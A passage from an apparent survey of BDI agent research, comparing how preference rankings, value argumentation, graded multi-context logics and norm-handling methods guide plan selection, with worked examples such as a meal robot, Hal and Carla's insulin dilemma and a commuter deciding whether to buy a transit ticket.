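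Bindings can make it hard to find any workable course of action, let alone the best one. Satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science, shows why. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false statements can meet a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". A programmer could write one goal for each statement, with one plan that makes it true and another that makes it false. Each condition would become a further goal, with one plan for each way to meet it. A course of action would then exist exactly when all the conditions can hold together. A method that quickly solved every goal-plan tree would therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem, and nobody knows of a method that does. Winikoff and Cranefield cite a related result by Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, who showed that checking whether an agent can carry out a tree with limited resources is equally hard.

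This concerns the worst case, and practical problems are often much easier. A large number of executions also doesn't always mean a lot of work. Winikoff and Cranefield counted executions to measure how hard BDI programs are to test, and concluded that testing every path through a whole program was not feasible. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) then used a less demanding standard, which only requires the tests to cover every branch of the program. For the tree with 21 goals, 141 tests were enough. A solver can similarly reject large groups of meals without examining each one, but how many it can reject depends on the tree and the annotations.

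The available timings are inconclusive. Dasgupta and Ghose tested CASO on randomly generated programs, most of them with three options at each choice, three levels of look-ahead, and five variables and two constraints per plan. They varied one of these settings at a time. The depth of look-ahead had a larger effect than the number of variables or constraints, as the formula for executions would suggest. The times were all in the millisecond range, but the programs were small. The journal version, Dasgupta and Ghose (2010), still describes the results as preliminary.

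In their review, Morgan and Wyner found that complexity was the most common limitation, and they doubt that some of the systems could compare all the possible outcomes in real time. They add that some authors may only have wanted to explore how such reasoning works. How fast the solver has to be depends on the task. A robot planning dinner can wait several seconds for an answer, but one choosing how to catch a falling user cannot. For dinner, the programmer can also set a time limit and accept the best meal found so far, which may be good enough even if the solver has not proved it is the best.

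## What do methods that rank plans by preference do differently?

Most methods for guiding a BDI agent's choices rank the plans for one goal by preferences that a user or programmer has stated, without using a constraint solver. The agent tries the highest-ranked plan first and moves on to the next if it fails. This takes much less computing than optimising over the whole goal-plan tree. But each ranking covers only one goal, so it may not reflect how the choice affects the rest of the task.

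### Preferences about results

Visser and colleagues let users state preferences about the results of a goal, without mentioning plans. In their example of a program that books holidays, a user can ask for a five-star hotel without knowing which plan books one, and the same program can serve users with different tastes.

The agent then has to work out which plans could lead to the result. The programmer labels the plans at the bottom of the tree with their results and costs, and before the agent starts, a program passes these labels up the tree as summaries. For example, one plan books a five-star hotel and another a three-star one, so the summary for booking a hotel lists both ratings. The agent chooses between a hotel and a backpacker hostel higher up the tree, before it reaches these plans. It can use the summaries to tell that only the hotel branch can lead to five stars.

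Summaries lose some information because they list the possibilities for each property separately. Suppose one airline took only credit cards and another only debit cards. The summary for flying would list both airlines and both kinds of card, so flying would look perfect to a user who wanted to fly with the first airline and pay by debit card.

The agent ranks the plans for a goal by scoring each one from 0 (best) to 100 on every preference and adding up the scores. In one test, a backpacker prefers the train to the plane and also wants to spend as little as possible. The train costs at least 115 and the plane at least 110. The train scores 0 for transport and 100 for cost, while the plane scores 100 for transport and 0 for cost. The totals are equal, so the agent may choose either. The cheapest plan always scores 0 for cost and every other plan scores 100, regardless of how much more it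 costs.

This way of scoring costs also makes the ranking depend on which other plans are available. The same backpacker wants a backpack, and wants luggage that is large and cheap:

| Luggage | Price | Score at first | Score once the 30-litre backpack is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-litre backpack | 80 | 100 | – |
| 40-litre backpack | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| 50-litre backpack | 180 | 100 | 100 |
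| 40-litre travel bag | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| 50-litre suitcase | 300 | 200 | 200 |

At first the suitcase ranks above the travel bag. Without the smallest backpack, the travel bag is one of the two cheapest options left and moves above the suitcase in the ranking, although neither has changed. When the researchers made all three backpack purchases fail, the agent bought the travel bag.

Preferences can also have conditions, which link choices in different parts of the tree. In another test, a businessman wants a suitcase, but prefers 40-litre luggage if he stays in a three-star hotel. The agent therefore books the hotel before it buys the luggage, if the programmer has not fixed their order. When the five-star booking fails, it buys a 40-litre travel bag. The user has to state every such link, so the agent can still overspend on the hotel.

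The tests show how the scoring works on an example with 200 possible holidays. Visser and colleagues did not ask users whether they liked the results. They describe the extra computing time as negligible but did not measure it.

### Scores that depend on the situation

Programmers often put preferences into context conditions, where they do not belong. *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* (Padgham and Singh, 2013) gives the example of an agent that can fly or take the train between two cities. Flying is usually better, but the train is better for distances under 500 km. A programmer may therefore restrict the flying plan to longer distances. If the train is full on a shorter trip, the agent then cannot fly either, because the condition has ruled out a good backup.

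Padgham and Singh keep the context condition for what is possible and add a separate score for what is desirable. Each plan has a default score and a list of formulas with their own scores, which the agent checks against its current beliefs. Here, higher is better:

| Plan | Default | Scores in particular situations |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5 | 2 if the airline's rating is below 2; 7 if it is above 4; −10 during a volcanic ash warning |
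| Train | 3 | 8 if the distance is under 500 km |

The agent scores each possible flight separately. On a long trip, a flight with a five-star airline (7) scores higher than the train (3), but a flight with a one-star airline (2) scores lower.

Sometimes several formulas hold at once. For a five-star airline during an ash warning, the scores are 7 and −10, and the programmer has to decide how to combine them. If the agent adds them, flying scores −3 and the agent takes the train. If it uses the higher score, flying scores 7 and the agent ignores the ash. With either rule, a specific formula replaces the more general ones it implies. For example, a good airline might be worth 5 and a non-stop flight 3, but a non-stop flight with a good airline might be worth 10. Such a flight scores 10 rather than 18, the sum of all three.

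These scores do not account for later steps. Padgham and Singh exclude preferences that would require planning, such as a traveller's preference for a better airline only if enough money remains for the hotel. The score can also depend on whether the flight is for a conference or a holiday only if the programmer records this as a belief. The method is available as an add-on library for Jadex, a BDI platform that Visser and colleagues also used. Padgham and Singh had not yet tested whether non-programmers could write or understand the formulas.

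### Broad objectives and uncertain outcomes

Preferences about airlines and luggage are useful only for travel. Nunes and Luck instead use softgoals, which are broad objectives that a plan can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree, such as safety or comfort. Each softgoal has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The programmer estimates how well each plan serves each softgoal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how likely each outcome is. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest utility:

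```
utility(plan) =    Σ       weight(softgoal) × expected contribution(plan, softgoal)
                softgoals
```

Nunes and Luck tested this on a simulated commuter who can take a bicycle, bus, car or motorcycle. The motorcycle is the fastest if nothing goes wrong. It has a 35% chance of contributing 0.77 to speed, a 35% chance of contributing 0.88, and a 30% chance of a crash, which reduces the contribution to 0. Its expected contribution is 0.35 × 0.77 + 0.35 × 0.88 ≈ 0.58. The car is slower but half as likely to crash, and its expected contribution is about 0.59, so a commuter who cared only about speed would take the car.

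Across 5,000 rounds with randomly chosen weights, the method achieved an average satisfaction of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for choosing at random and 0.64 for always taking the car. The advantage over always driving is small, even though the test favoured the method by calculating satisfaction from the same weights and probabilities that the agent used to choose. The result confirms that the algorithm works as intended, but real commuters might have been less satisfied.

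If a plan has sub-goals, the program can estimate the plan's contributions by averaging over the plans for each sub-goal. For example, two plans that contribute 0.4 and 0.6 give their sub-goal 0.5. This is often too pessimistic, since the agent will later choose the plan that suits the user's weights. Nunes and Luck use the average because those weights can change while the agent is running. Visser and colleagues' summaries are too optimistic instead, since they give a plan full credit for any result it might lead to.

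### Preferences without numbers

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than by how much. A CP-net is a set of such preference statements, where CP stands for *ceteris paribus*, or "all else equal". In a CP-net, "I prefer flying to driving" means only that the person would fly if the two trips were the same in every other respect. A statement can also have a condition, such as "I prefer driving to flying if the destination is close".

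Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, in *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents*, use conditional preference statements to order the plans in the source file. Their travel assistant can pay for a reservation online or in cash, and its user prefers to pay online for travel but not for accommodation. Before the agent starts, a compiler writes two versions of the reservation plans, one for travel that lists the online plan first and another that lists the cash plan first. The interpreter runs the first applicable plan, as usual, and the second remains available as a backup.

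The compiler considers the goals that a plan might serve and the sub-goals it might lead to. It assumes the best case for choices further down the tree because the agent itself will make them.

Without numbers, some pairs of options remain unranked. The user in this example would rather not reserve anything for a trip, but would also rather pay online. Driving needs no reservation, so there is nothing to pay online, while flying needs a reservation that the user can pay for online. Since the two trips differ in both respects, the "all else equal" statements do not determine which is better. The published example nevertheless puts driving first. Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues assume that the preferences can rank all the plans, and suggest that a later version could ask the user when they cannot.

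A second paper by Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, *Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents*, extends the method to preferences about states of the world, such as winning a match. The programmer must also state the expected effects of each basic action. A logic solver then works out where each plan could lead from every possible starting situation. Even a small program with three ways of playing a match produced 192 possible runs, and Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues acknowledge that the full search is intractable in general.

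However, this search runs before the agent starts, so it does not slow the agent down afterwards. The usual objection to choosing in advance, that the agent cannot react to new information, is weaker here because the compiled file contains a ranking for each situation and the agent uses its latest beliefs to pick the one that applies. The agent needs a new file only if the preferences change.

In the group's later work, the agent checks its preferences against its beliefs as it runs, instead of compiling them into a fixed order. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) describes an agent that has to order a meal but has no instructions about which one. With two soups, two main courses and two wines, it has eight options. In a French restaurant it prefers fish to meat, vegetable soup with fish, and red wine with vegetable soup, so it orders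 all three. In an Italian restaurant it prefers meat, which leads it to choose fish soup and white wine. Checking preferences at run time requires a small change to the interpreter, and the agent does not look ahead.

### Plans with a personality

*VEsNA-Pro* (Gatti, Casale and colleagues, 2026) ranks plans by how well they suit the agent's personality. It labels Jason plans with traits such as conscientiousness and extroversion, each on a scale from −1 to +1. The agent has its own score for each trait and chooses the plan that matches best. The method is designed for video games, where many characters can share one set of plans and still behave differently. For example, a conscientious character asked why they are in the office at 6:30 a.m. might mention a deadline, while an extroverted one might mention an all-night party.

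Which plan is chosen depends on how the programmer measures the match. Suppose a character with an extroversion of 0.3 can make small talk (labelled 0.3) or throw a party (labelled 1). One proposed measure uses the distance between the numbers, which gives small talk 1 and the party 0.65, so the character makes small talk. Another uses their product, which gives small talk about 0.55 and the party 0.65, so the character throws the party.

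Plans can also change the character's mood, which influences later choices. Cranefield and colleagues' value state works similarly, but the effect can be the opposite. In their model a healthy meal makes health less urgent, while in Gatti and colleagues' model a quarrel might make a character angrier, so that angry plans match the mood even better the next time.

Personality traits describe how a character tends to behave, and do not imply that the behaviour is good. Gatti and colleagues therefore evaluated believability by asking more than 90 people to judge the characters' personalities from their conversations. A care robot would need a different test, because its choices have to be good for its user.

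### Comparing the methods

The last row of the table shows the solver-based method for comparison.

| Method | Is the interpreter modified? | Does it consider distant choices? | Does it need numbers? | What can change the ranking at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visser and colleagues | No, it uses Jadex's own plans for choosing plans | Those further down the tree, and others if the user states the link | Yes | Plan failures and earlier results |
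| Padgham and Singh | No, it uses an add-on library | No | Yes | Beliefs |
| Nunes and Luck | Yes, they extend the platform with a new selection function | Those further down the tree, as an average | Yes, including probabilities | New weights |
| Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues | No | Yes, assuming the best case | No | Beliefs and current goals, within the compiled rankings |
| Mohajeriparizi and colleagues | Slightly | No | No | Beliefs |
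| Gatti and colleagues | Yes, in how it selects plans | No | Yes | Moods |
| Cranefield and colleagues | No | Yes, across the whole tree | Yes | Value states, at the next solver call |

Compiling comes closest to the solver in how far it looks ahead, and has the same difficulty with large programs. The other methods avoid this by considering less of the tree.

### What values add to preferences

Cranefield and colleagues recommend values for agents that face many unrelated decisions. Values should make such an agent more consistent, because a few stable priorities can guide all of these decisions, whereas a preference for one airline over another doesn't help it choose dinner.

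Two of the preference papers support part of this argument. Visser and colleagues concede that their preferences may be a technical, low-level version of what users actually want. A student and a rich businessman might both like the most luxurious hotel but choose differently only because of their budgets. Visser and colleagues therefore propose a higher-level language that a program could translate into detailed preferences. Nunes and Luck argue that preferences about the details of plans may be hard to reuse. They also mention that the decision-making literature uses "values" for what they call softgoals.

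Softgoals are values in the sense used here, so a programmer who wants the same priorities to guide unrelated choices could use Nunes and Luck's formula, without targets or value states. A value state lets earlier tasks influence later ones, so a week of pizza also makes the robot more likely to suggest walking to the shops. A softgoal's weight, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes it.

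General priorities can also save work, but only in a large program. If an agent has 50 goals with three plans each, changing the importance of wealth once can replace reviewing 50 rankings. However, someone must first estimate how each of the 150 plans affects each value. For a program that only books holidays, asking users what they prefer is probably easier.

Values do not guarantee consistency either. A programmer who sets the saliences carelessly could make health decisive at lunch and irrelevant at dinner. Errors in the annotations have a similar effect, because the agent then misjudges consequences even when its priorities are right.

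Some preferences also have no obvious value behind them. For example, a user may like pizza more than toast. The meal robot's annotations for desire record this kind of preference, and the programmer has to enter them for every dish. An agent that reasons with values therefore still needs information about its user's preferences.

The tests of these methods provide no direct evidence of greater consistency, because none of them gave the same agent two unrelated decisions. Visser and colleagues tested holiday bookings, Nunes and Luck a commute, and Cranefield and colleagues a single meal. The stability of people's values is indirect evidence, but Tzeng and Dignum's factory dispute illustrates that a shared value does not determine what to do. A better test would estimate people's priorities from their choices of meals and check how well those priorities predict their choices of transport.

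## What changes when values become part of the agent's architecture?

When values are part of the architecture, they can affect which goals an agent adopts and drops, as well as how it pursues them. In the meal robot, by contrast, the user's hunger triggers the goal of making dinner, and health affects only the choice of dish. If the user wasn't hungry, the robot would do nothing even if their health fell to 5 out of 100. Designs that let values affect goals change how the agent deliberates, so they lose some of the convenience of an unmodified interpreter.

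### Arguments for and against an action

In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney give a BDI agent values alongside its beliefs and desires. For each desire, the agent records how far achieving it promotes or demotes a value, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can then justify an action with an argument in a fixed form: in the present circumstances, the action will lead to new circumstances, which achieve a goal, which promotes a value. For example, the user is hungry and there is a dinner in the freezer, so the robot should heat the dinner to give the user a balanced meal, which promotes health.

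This argument stands unless someone finds a fault in it, and Atkinson and colleagues list eleven questions that can expose one. Some concern facts, such as whether the freezer contains a dinner, and others concern alternatives and side effects, such as whether the action demotes another value. If an agent's beliefs give it grounds to raise a question, the question becomes a counterargument that attacks the original argument.

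The agent settles these conflicts with a value-based argumentation framework, which Bench-Capon introduced in 2003. It has a set of arguments, a list of which argument attacks which, a value for each argument, and a ranking of the values. Different people, or audiences, can rank the values differently. An argument defeats the one it attacks unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher. Arguments about facts have the special value "truth", which always ranks highest because nobody can choose what is true.

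The agent then looks for the preferred extension, which is the largest set of arguments that meets two conditions. No argument in the set defeats another, and if an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that outside argument. For a given ranking, this set is unique and non-empty, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments that share one value. The actions supported by the arguments in the set become the agent's intentions.

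### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Atkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known moral dilemma. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla has some at home, but Hal has no permission to enter her house. Here are three arguments about what he should do:

- *Take*: Hal should take the insulin to stay alive (life).
- *Leave*: Hal should leave it because it belongs to Carla (property).
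- *Danger*: Hal should not take it because Carla would have none left and might die (life).

*Take* and *Leave* attack each other, and *Danger* attacks *Take*. Suppose life ranks above property. *Leave*'s attack on *Take* fails, but *Danger* defeats *Take* because both appeal to life. *Take* would have defeated *Leave*, but since *Take* is itself defeated, the agent accepts *Leave* and *Danger*. If property ranks above life, *Leave* and *Danger* both defeat *Take*, and the agent accepts the same two arguments, so Hal must leave the insulin under either ranking.

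The ranking does matter for other combinations of arguments:

| Arguments under consideration | Life ranks higher | Property ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| *Take* and *Leave* | Take it | Leave it |
| Adding *Danger* | Leave it | Leave it |
| Adding that Carla has plenty of insulin (truth) | Take it | Leave it |
| Adding that Hal should replace what he takes (property) | Take it and replace it | Take it and replace it |

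Carla only assumed that Hal would leave her with nothing, while Hal knows that she has enough. His argument from this fact defeats *Danger* however the values are ranked, leaving only a conflict between life and property. The offer to replace the insulin resolves this conflict by defeating *Leave*. Both arguments are based on property, so even someone who ranks property first can accept that Hal takes the insulin.

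The published diagram shows *Leave* attacking *Take* but omits the reverse attack, which Atkinson and colleagues mention only in a footnote. The reverse attack is necessary because without it, someone who ranked life first would have no argument that defeats *Leave*, and would accept both that Hal should take the insulin and that he should not.

A programmer has to supply less numerical information for this method than for the constraint solver, because the outcome depends on the ranking of the values and only the sign of each effect on the scale from −1 to 1, not its size. A tiny benefit to life therefore outweighs any loss of property. The method also keeps no record of how well each value is currently satisfied, so a meal robot that ranked health above enjoyment would reject pizza even after a month of salads.

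### Adding goals and whole plans

*States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) revises the argument scheme to explain why an action promotes a value. In the formal model that preceded it, the programmer labelled each change of state with the values it promoted or demoted. The revised version replaces these labels with rules that refer to goals. For example, a rule might specify that wealth increases if the agent has 100 dollars after an action and did not have them before, so an agent that already had the money gains no wealth by reaching the same state.

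In this model the agent derives its desires from its values and the actions available to it, instead of taking them from a fixed list. It works out which goals each action would achieve, then uses the rules to find the values those goals promote. The same state can therefore be desirable at one time and not at another. For example, someone may want to visit New Orleans but not live there, and a fixed goal of being in New Orleans would have to be deleted at the right moment. Agents can also have different rules, so they can disagree about what counts as promoting a value as well as about which value matters more.

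Morgan and Wyner ask whether agents in this literature have goals, or only make choices that fit their values and happen to lead to good outcomes. The difference matters because an agent with an explicit goal can accept a worse step now for a better result later. *States, goals and values* gives its agents explicit goals, but it justifies an action only by the state that immediately follows and leaves longer sequences to separate work.

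Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, apply arguments to whole plans. They use modal logic, in this case a logic for describing what is true after a series of actions, to check which plans achieve the goal and which values each plan promotes or demotes on the way. Their example is a robot that has three routes to a pharmacy:

| Route | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|
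| Through the neighbour's garden | – | Privacy |
| Over the road without using the crossing | Privacy | Safety |
| The longer way, through water | Privacy, safety | The robot's own good condition |

Each value that a route promotes gives the robot an argument for taking it, and each value that the route demotes gives an argument against. Arguments for different routes attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same route. If safety ranks first, good condition second and privacy third, the robot takes the longer route and gets wet. Luo and colleagues prove that an acceptable set of arguments never supports two plans at once.

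Argumentation over values may also support no plan. Suppose a robot fetching medicine from a pharmacy has three possible routes, and ranks its own good condition first, then safety, then privacy. The arguments against the second and third routes defeat every argument for them. The first route, through the garden, has no argument for it, because it promotes no value and reaching the pharmacy does not count as a value. The robot therefore has no acceptable plan and its user gets no medicine, whereas a constraint solver would return the least harmful route.

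The method also does not offset gains against losses. If the meal robot walks to fetch a pizza, the walk is a health argument for the plan and the pizza is a health argument against it. The two arguments defeat each other, whereas the solver computes a net loss of 1 point. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning for Value Alignment* presents a framework intended to combine this kind of numerical reasoning with reasoning about qualitative values.

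### Components with their own logics

Another way to build in values is to give them their own component. A multi-context system divides the agent into components called contexts, each with its own language, axioms and rules of inference, so beliefs can follow one logic and desires another. Bridge rules pass conclusions between contexts. For example, if one context has derived A and another has derived B, a bridge rule might add C to a third.

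In *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, Casali, Godo and Sierra use this structure for an agent whose beliefs, desires and intentions all have degrees between 0 and 1. Their example is a travel assistant for María, who lives in Buenos Aires and wants a holiday. Her desire to go to the mountains has degree 0.8, her desire to go rafting has degree 0.6, and her rejection of travelling more than 1,000 km has degree 0.7. The desire context stores wishes and rejections separately, so a mountain resort more than 1,000 km away is both desirable (0.8) and unwelcome (0.7).

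Bridge rules copy María's desires and the agent's beliefs into a planning context, which looks for feasible holidays and works out their costs. A further rule combines the results into an intention:

```
desire context:     María wants G to degree d
belief context:     plan P will satisfy this desire with probability r
planning context:   P is feasible and costs c
─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
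intention context:  intend G through P, to degree h(r × (u(d) − c))
```

Here *u(d)* is the most María would pay for something she wants to degree *d*, and *h* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses the plan with the highest degree of intention.

Suppose María would pay up to 1,000 dollars for the mountains and 500 for rafting. A mountain trip costs 600 and has a 50% chance of satisfying her, while a rafting trip costs 300 and has a 90% chance. Before conversion, the mountain trip scores 0.5 × (1,000 − 600) = 200 and the rafting trip scores 0.9 × (500 − 300) = 180, so the agent recommends the mountains. But the formula multiplies the cost by the probability too, as though María got a refund whenever a trip disappointed her. If she pays either way, the mountain trip is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 600 = −100 on average, and the rafting trip is worth 0.9 × 500 − 300 = 150.

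In *On Intentional and Social Agents with Graded Attitudes*, Casali (2008) built an agent with graded attitudes to recommend holidays in Argentina. It gave better results than versions without degrees, which supports using degrees, but it worked with tourists' preferences and had no separate values.

Because each context is separate, a designer can add new ones. *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments* (Criado, Argente and colleagues) adds two contexts for norms to this graded agent and tests the result on a simulated firefighter. A designer can also add a context for values, which records how far a state promotes or demotes each value. For the meal robot, this context might record that a walk promotes health to degree 0.6. If the robot believed to degree 0.9 that its user had not been out all day, a bridge rule could multiply the two numbers and add a desire of degree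 0.54 for a walk. The programmer would not have to give the robot this goal in advance.

The bridge rules that connect the contexts can also create contradictions. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) notes that a multi-context system can be inconsistent even when each context is consistent on its own. For example, one bridge rule might add a desire for a walk while another adds a desire to stay indoors because of ice. A desire context that forbids opposite desires could accept either one, but not both. Most repairs disable some bridge rules and force others to apply.

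Casali and colleagues let the designer decide how much conflict to allow. Suppose María breaks her ankle and now rejects climbing to degree 1, although the agent has recorded that she wants it to degree 0.8. A permissive setting keeps both degrees, but under a stricter one their sum cannot exceed 1, so the agent has to withdraw one of them. Casali and colleagues leave the procedure for such revisions to later work.

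### Values in danger

Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*, make values a direct source of goals. Each value has a number for its importance, another for how widely society shares it, and a list of conditions that violate it. If the agent believes one of these conditions holds, the value is "at stake", and the agent can adopt the goal of restoring it. In one example, Max sees a robber trying to steal an old lady's necklace. This puts honesty at stake, so Max adopts the goal of restoring it and stops the robber, although he had no earlier goal involving the necklace.

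The agent chooses between plans by the emotions it expects them to cause. Achieving its own goals brings joy and blocking them brings distress. Restoring a value brings pride, and putting one at stake brings self-reproach. The published formulas combine into:

```
utility = (P / E) × (joy + pride − distress − self-reproach)
```

*P* is the plan's probability of success and *E* is the effort it takes. Joy and distress depend on the importance of the goals involved. Pride and self-reproach depend on the importance of the values involved and on how widely society shares them.

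In the main example, Max wants a chocolate candy that belongs to his friend Mary. He can steal it or ask for it. Suppose the candy and honesty each have an importance of 0.5, and honesty is shared to degree 0.3. Stealing has a 90% chance of success, asking has a 40% chance, and both take an effort of 1. Stealing then scores 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.27 and asking scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so Max asks. If the candy's importance rises to 2, stealing scores 1.08 and asking 0.8, so he steals it even though honesty matters to him as much as before. Battaglino and colleagues intend this weakness, since they want believable characters for interactive stories rather than ideal moral agents.

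Stealing may also be Max's only way to get the candy. Battaglino and colleagues write that he will then drop the goal if honesty matters more to him, but under their printed algorithm he would steal. The algorithm starts from the lowest possible utility and keeps the best plan it finds, so it selects stealing even though that plan's utility is −0.27. Starting from zero would solve the problem, because stealing would then score too low to be selected.

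Dividing by effort causes another problem when every plan has a negative score. If stealing took twice the effort, its score would rise from −0.27 to −0.135. A lower chance of success would also raise it. An agent forced to choose between bad plans would therefore pick a laborious theft with a low chance of success over an easy one.

After acting, the agent again compares what happened with its goals and values. If Max steals the candy and Mary refuses to have dinner with him, he feels remorse, which combines self-reproach over the theft with distress over the lost dinner. A virtual companion could use these emotions in conversation. When they published the model, Battaglino and colleagues had neither implemented it nor tested whether its emotions matched people's.

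### What an unmodified agent could do instead

A Jason programmer can imitate some of this without touching the interpreter. Suppose the part of the system that keeps the value state adds a belief whenever a value falls below a limit. An ordinary plan can respond by posting a goal:

```
+at_stake(health) <- VBR(restore_health).
```

The robot would now act when its user's health was poor, even if nobody was hungry. The programmer has to write such a plan for each value, whereas in Battaglino and colleagues' model one general rule covers every value.

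Giving up a goal is harder to imitate. The solver must choose one plan for each goal that arises, so it cannot reject a goal. The programmer could add a plan that does nothing and affects no value, and the solver would choose it if every other plan made matters worse. In Max's case, it would choose this plan over stealing if the loss of honesty outweighed the candy. But Jason treats a goal as achieved once its plan has finished, so the rest of the program would behave as if Max had the candy.

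The ability to accept objections is even harder to add. When Hal points out that Carla has plenty of insulin, he removes one argument and the agent re-evaluates the others. A user who disagrees that pizza lowers health by 5 points cannot raise that objection with the solver, because it takes the value annotations as given.

### The price of building values in

Changing the architecture makes existing programs harder to reuse. Atkinson and colleagues assume a plan library, as in an ordinary BDI system, but every plan in it must state its effects, and every desire must state the conditions that satisfy it. Jason plans contain neither. Battaglino and colleagues also need the probability of each effect and a planner that can use it. A company with hundreds of working Jason plans would have to supply all this, plus the information about values that the solver-based method also requires. Criado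 and colleagues could add norms to a multi-context agent while keeping most of its original design, which is a different kind of reuse.

Formal models let designers prove some properties of an agent before running it. Besides the results on argumentation, Casali and colleagues prove that their logics for desires and intentions are complete for finite sets of graded statements, so the agent's rules can derive every conclusion that follows from such a set. These proofs cover each context separately and do not rule out a contradiction introduced by a bridge rule. Programmers who leave the interpreter unmodified can rely on software that others have already used and tested, but they still have to check the rewritten plans and the solver's constraints.

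Computation is also a concern, because methods that compare whole plans face the same growth in possibilities as the solver. If Luo and colleagues' method treated each of the 128 successful executions in the small goal-plan tree as a plan, and each plan promoted four values, the agent would have 512 supporting arguments. Each would attack the 508 arguments for other plans, making 260,096 attacks before counting any objections. A program could avoid listing them all, but Luo and colleagues do not describe an implementation. Battaglino and colleagues limit the work by expanding each plan only partway before choosing, so their agent may overlook a later step that threatens a value.

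## How do values decide whether an agent keeps or breaks a norm?

Values can also guide how an agent responds to norms, the rules that a group or society sets. In a 2026 method that works with unmodified BDI languages, Winikoff and colleagues turn each norm into a goal with separate plans for keeping and breaking it. The agent compares the consequences of these plans as it would for any other goal, and its values influence which consequences it prefers. The agent can add steps to its plan to comply, break the norm knowingly, or switch to a plan that the norm does not affect.

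### The five parts of a norm

The programmer first writes the norm in a format called ADICO, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom introduced in 1995. The name comes from its five parts:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who has to follow the norm | Passengers on public transport |
| Deontic | "Must", "must not" or "may" | Must |
| Aim | An action or a state of affairs | Have a valid ticket |
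| Condition | When the norm applies | When riding public transport |
| Or else | The consequence of a violation | Pay a fine |

Winikoff and colleagues leave out norms that use "may", since a permission does not restrict anyone. The "or else" part is usually another norm, because the passenger could also refuse to pay the fine. This sequence of norms ends with a punishment that someone can impose by force.

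### From a norm to a goal-plan tree

Each norm becomes a small goal-plan tree with three plans. This is the one for the ticket norm:

```
GOAL  deal with the ticket norm
├─ PLAN  violate         (if a paying passenger)      do nothing
│                        [possible fine, loss of reputation]
├─ PLAN  conform         (if a paying passenger)      buy a ticket
│                        [ticket price, for the public good]
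└─ PLAN  not applicable  (if not a paying passenger)  do nothing
```

The context conditions come from the norm's attributes, and the action in the second plan comes from the norm's aim. The square brackets contain valuings, each of which assesses one option. The valuings for breaking the norm come from the "or else" part.

The programmer then links the agent's own plans to this tree. In the example, the agent's goal is to get to work, and it can walk, use a ride-sharing service, drive or take public transport. Only the public transport plan meets the norm's condition, so only that plan needs a link. The link's position depends on where the agent can comply. If only the station sells tickets, the link has to come after the agent arrives there and before it boards. In Jason, the link can be an extra sub-goal at that point in the plan.

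For a norm that forbids an action, the "violate" plan contains the action and the "conform" plan is empty. The programmer replaces every occurrence of the action in the agent's plans with a link to the norm's tree. In Winikoff and colleagues' example, phone calls are banned on public transport, and a passenger can conform by skipping the call and continuing the journey.

This pattern works less well when later steps depend on the forbidden action. Suppose the meal robot's building bans cooking after ten o'clock. If the robot complied by running an empty plan, Jason would treat the cooking as done, and the robot would go on to serve a dinner that was still frozen. The programmer would have to make the "conform" plan fail instead, so that the robot looked for another meal.

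### Choosing the best plan

Before choosing how to travel, the agent needs to know what the norm adds to the cost of public transport. The method therefore passes the valuings in the norm's tree back along the link to the plan that leads to that tree. Without this step, public transport would appear free, because the ticket price and the risk of a fine belong to a different goal.

The agent also has a preference relation, which specifies when one set of valuings is preferable to another. A plan is "best" if no other applicable plan for the same goal has preferable valuings. In slightly simplified Jason, the rule and a plan that uses it look like this:

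```
best(Goal, P) :-
    applicable(Goal, P) & valuing(P, V) &
    not (applicable(Goal, Q) & Q \== P &
         valuing(Q, W) & pref(W, V)).

+!get_to_work : have(car) & best(get_to_work, drive_plan)
    <- !drive.
```

The agent now drives only if it has a car and no other available plan is preferable. As in Cranefield and colleagues' method, an extra context condition filters the plans. But here the condition compares the plans each time the agent chooses one for the goal, so the agent uses its latest beliefs and doesn't need a solver.

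The preferences do not have to be numerical or cover every pair of options. If the agent has no preference between two plans and no other plan is preferable to either, both are best, and Jason's default rule takes the one that comes first in the file. However, the preferences must not form a circle, so that at least one applicable plan is always best. If the agent preferred driving to the train, the train to walking and walking to driving, another plan would be preferable to each one, so none would be best and the goal would fail.

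### Riding with or without a ticket

In the example, the agent prefers faster options and uses cost only to choose between options of equal speed. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it is. Medium-speed public transport then counts as being as fast as driving and ride-sharing. The relative costs are 3 for ride-sharing, 2 for driving, 1 for a ticket and 1.5 for the expected fine, which accounts for the chance of getting caught.

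The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how much it values spending on the public good. A factor below 1 makes the ticket seem cheaper, because the money supports a service that benefits everyone. Winikoff and colleagues report the agent's choice in six situations:

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| Does not value sustainability, has a car | Drives |
| Does not value sustainability, has no car | Uses ride-sharing |
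| Values sustainability, does not need a ticket | Takes public transport |
| Values sustainability, factor 0.5 | Takes public transport and buys a ticket |
| Values sustainability, factor 2 | Takes public transport without a ticket |
| Values sustainability, factor 1, has a car that is cheaper to use than either a ticket or the expected fine | Drives |

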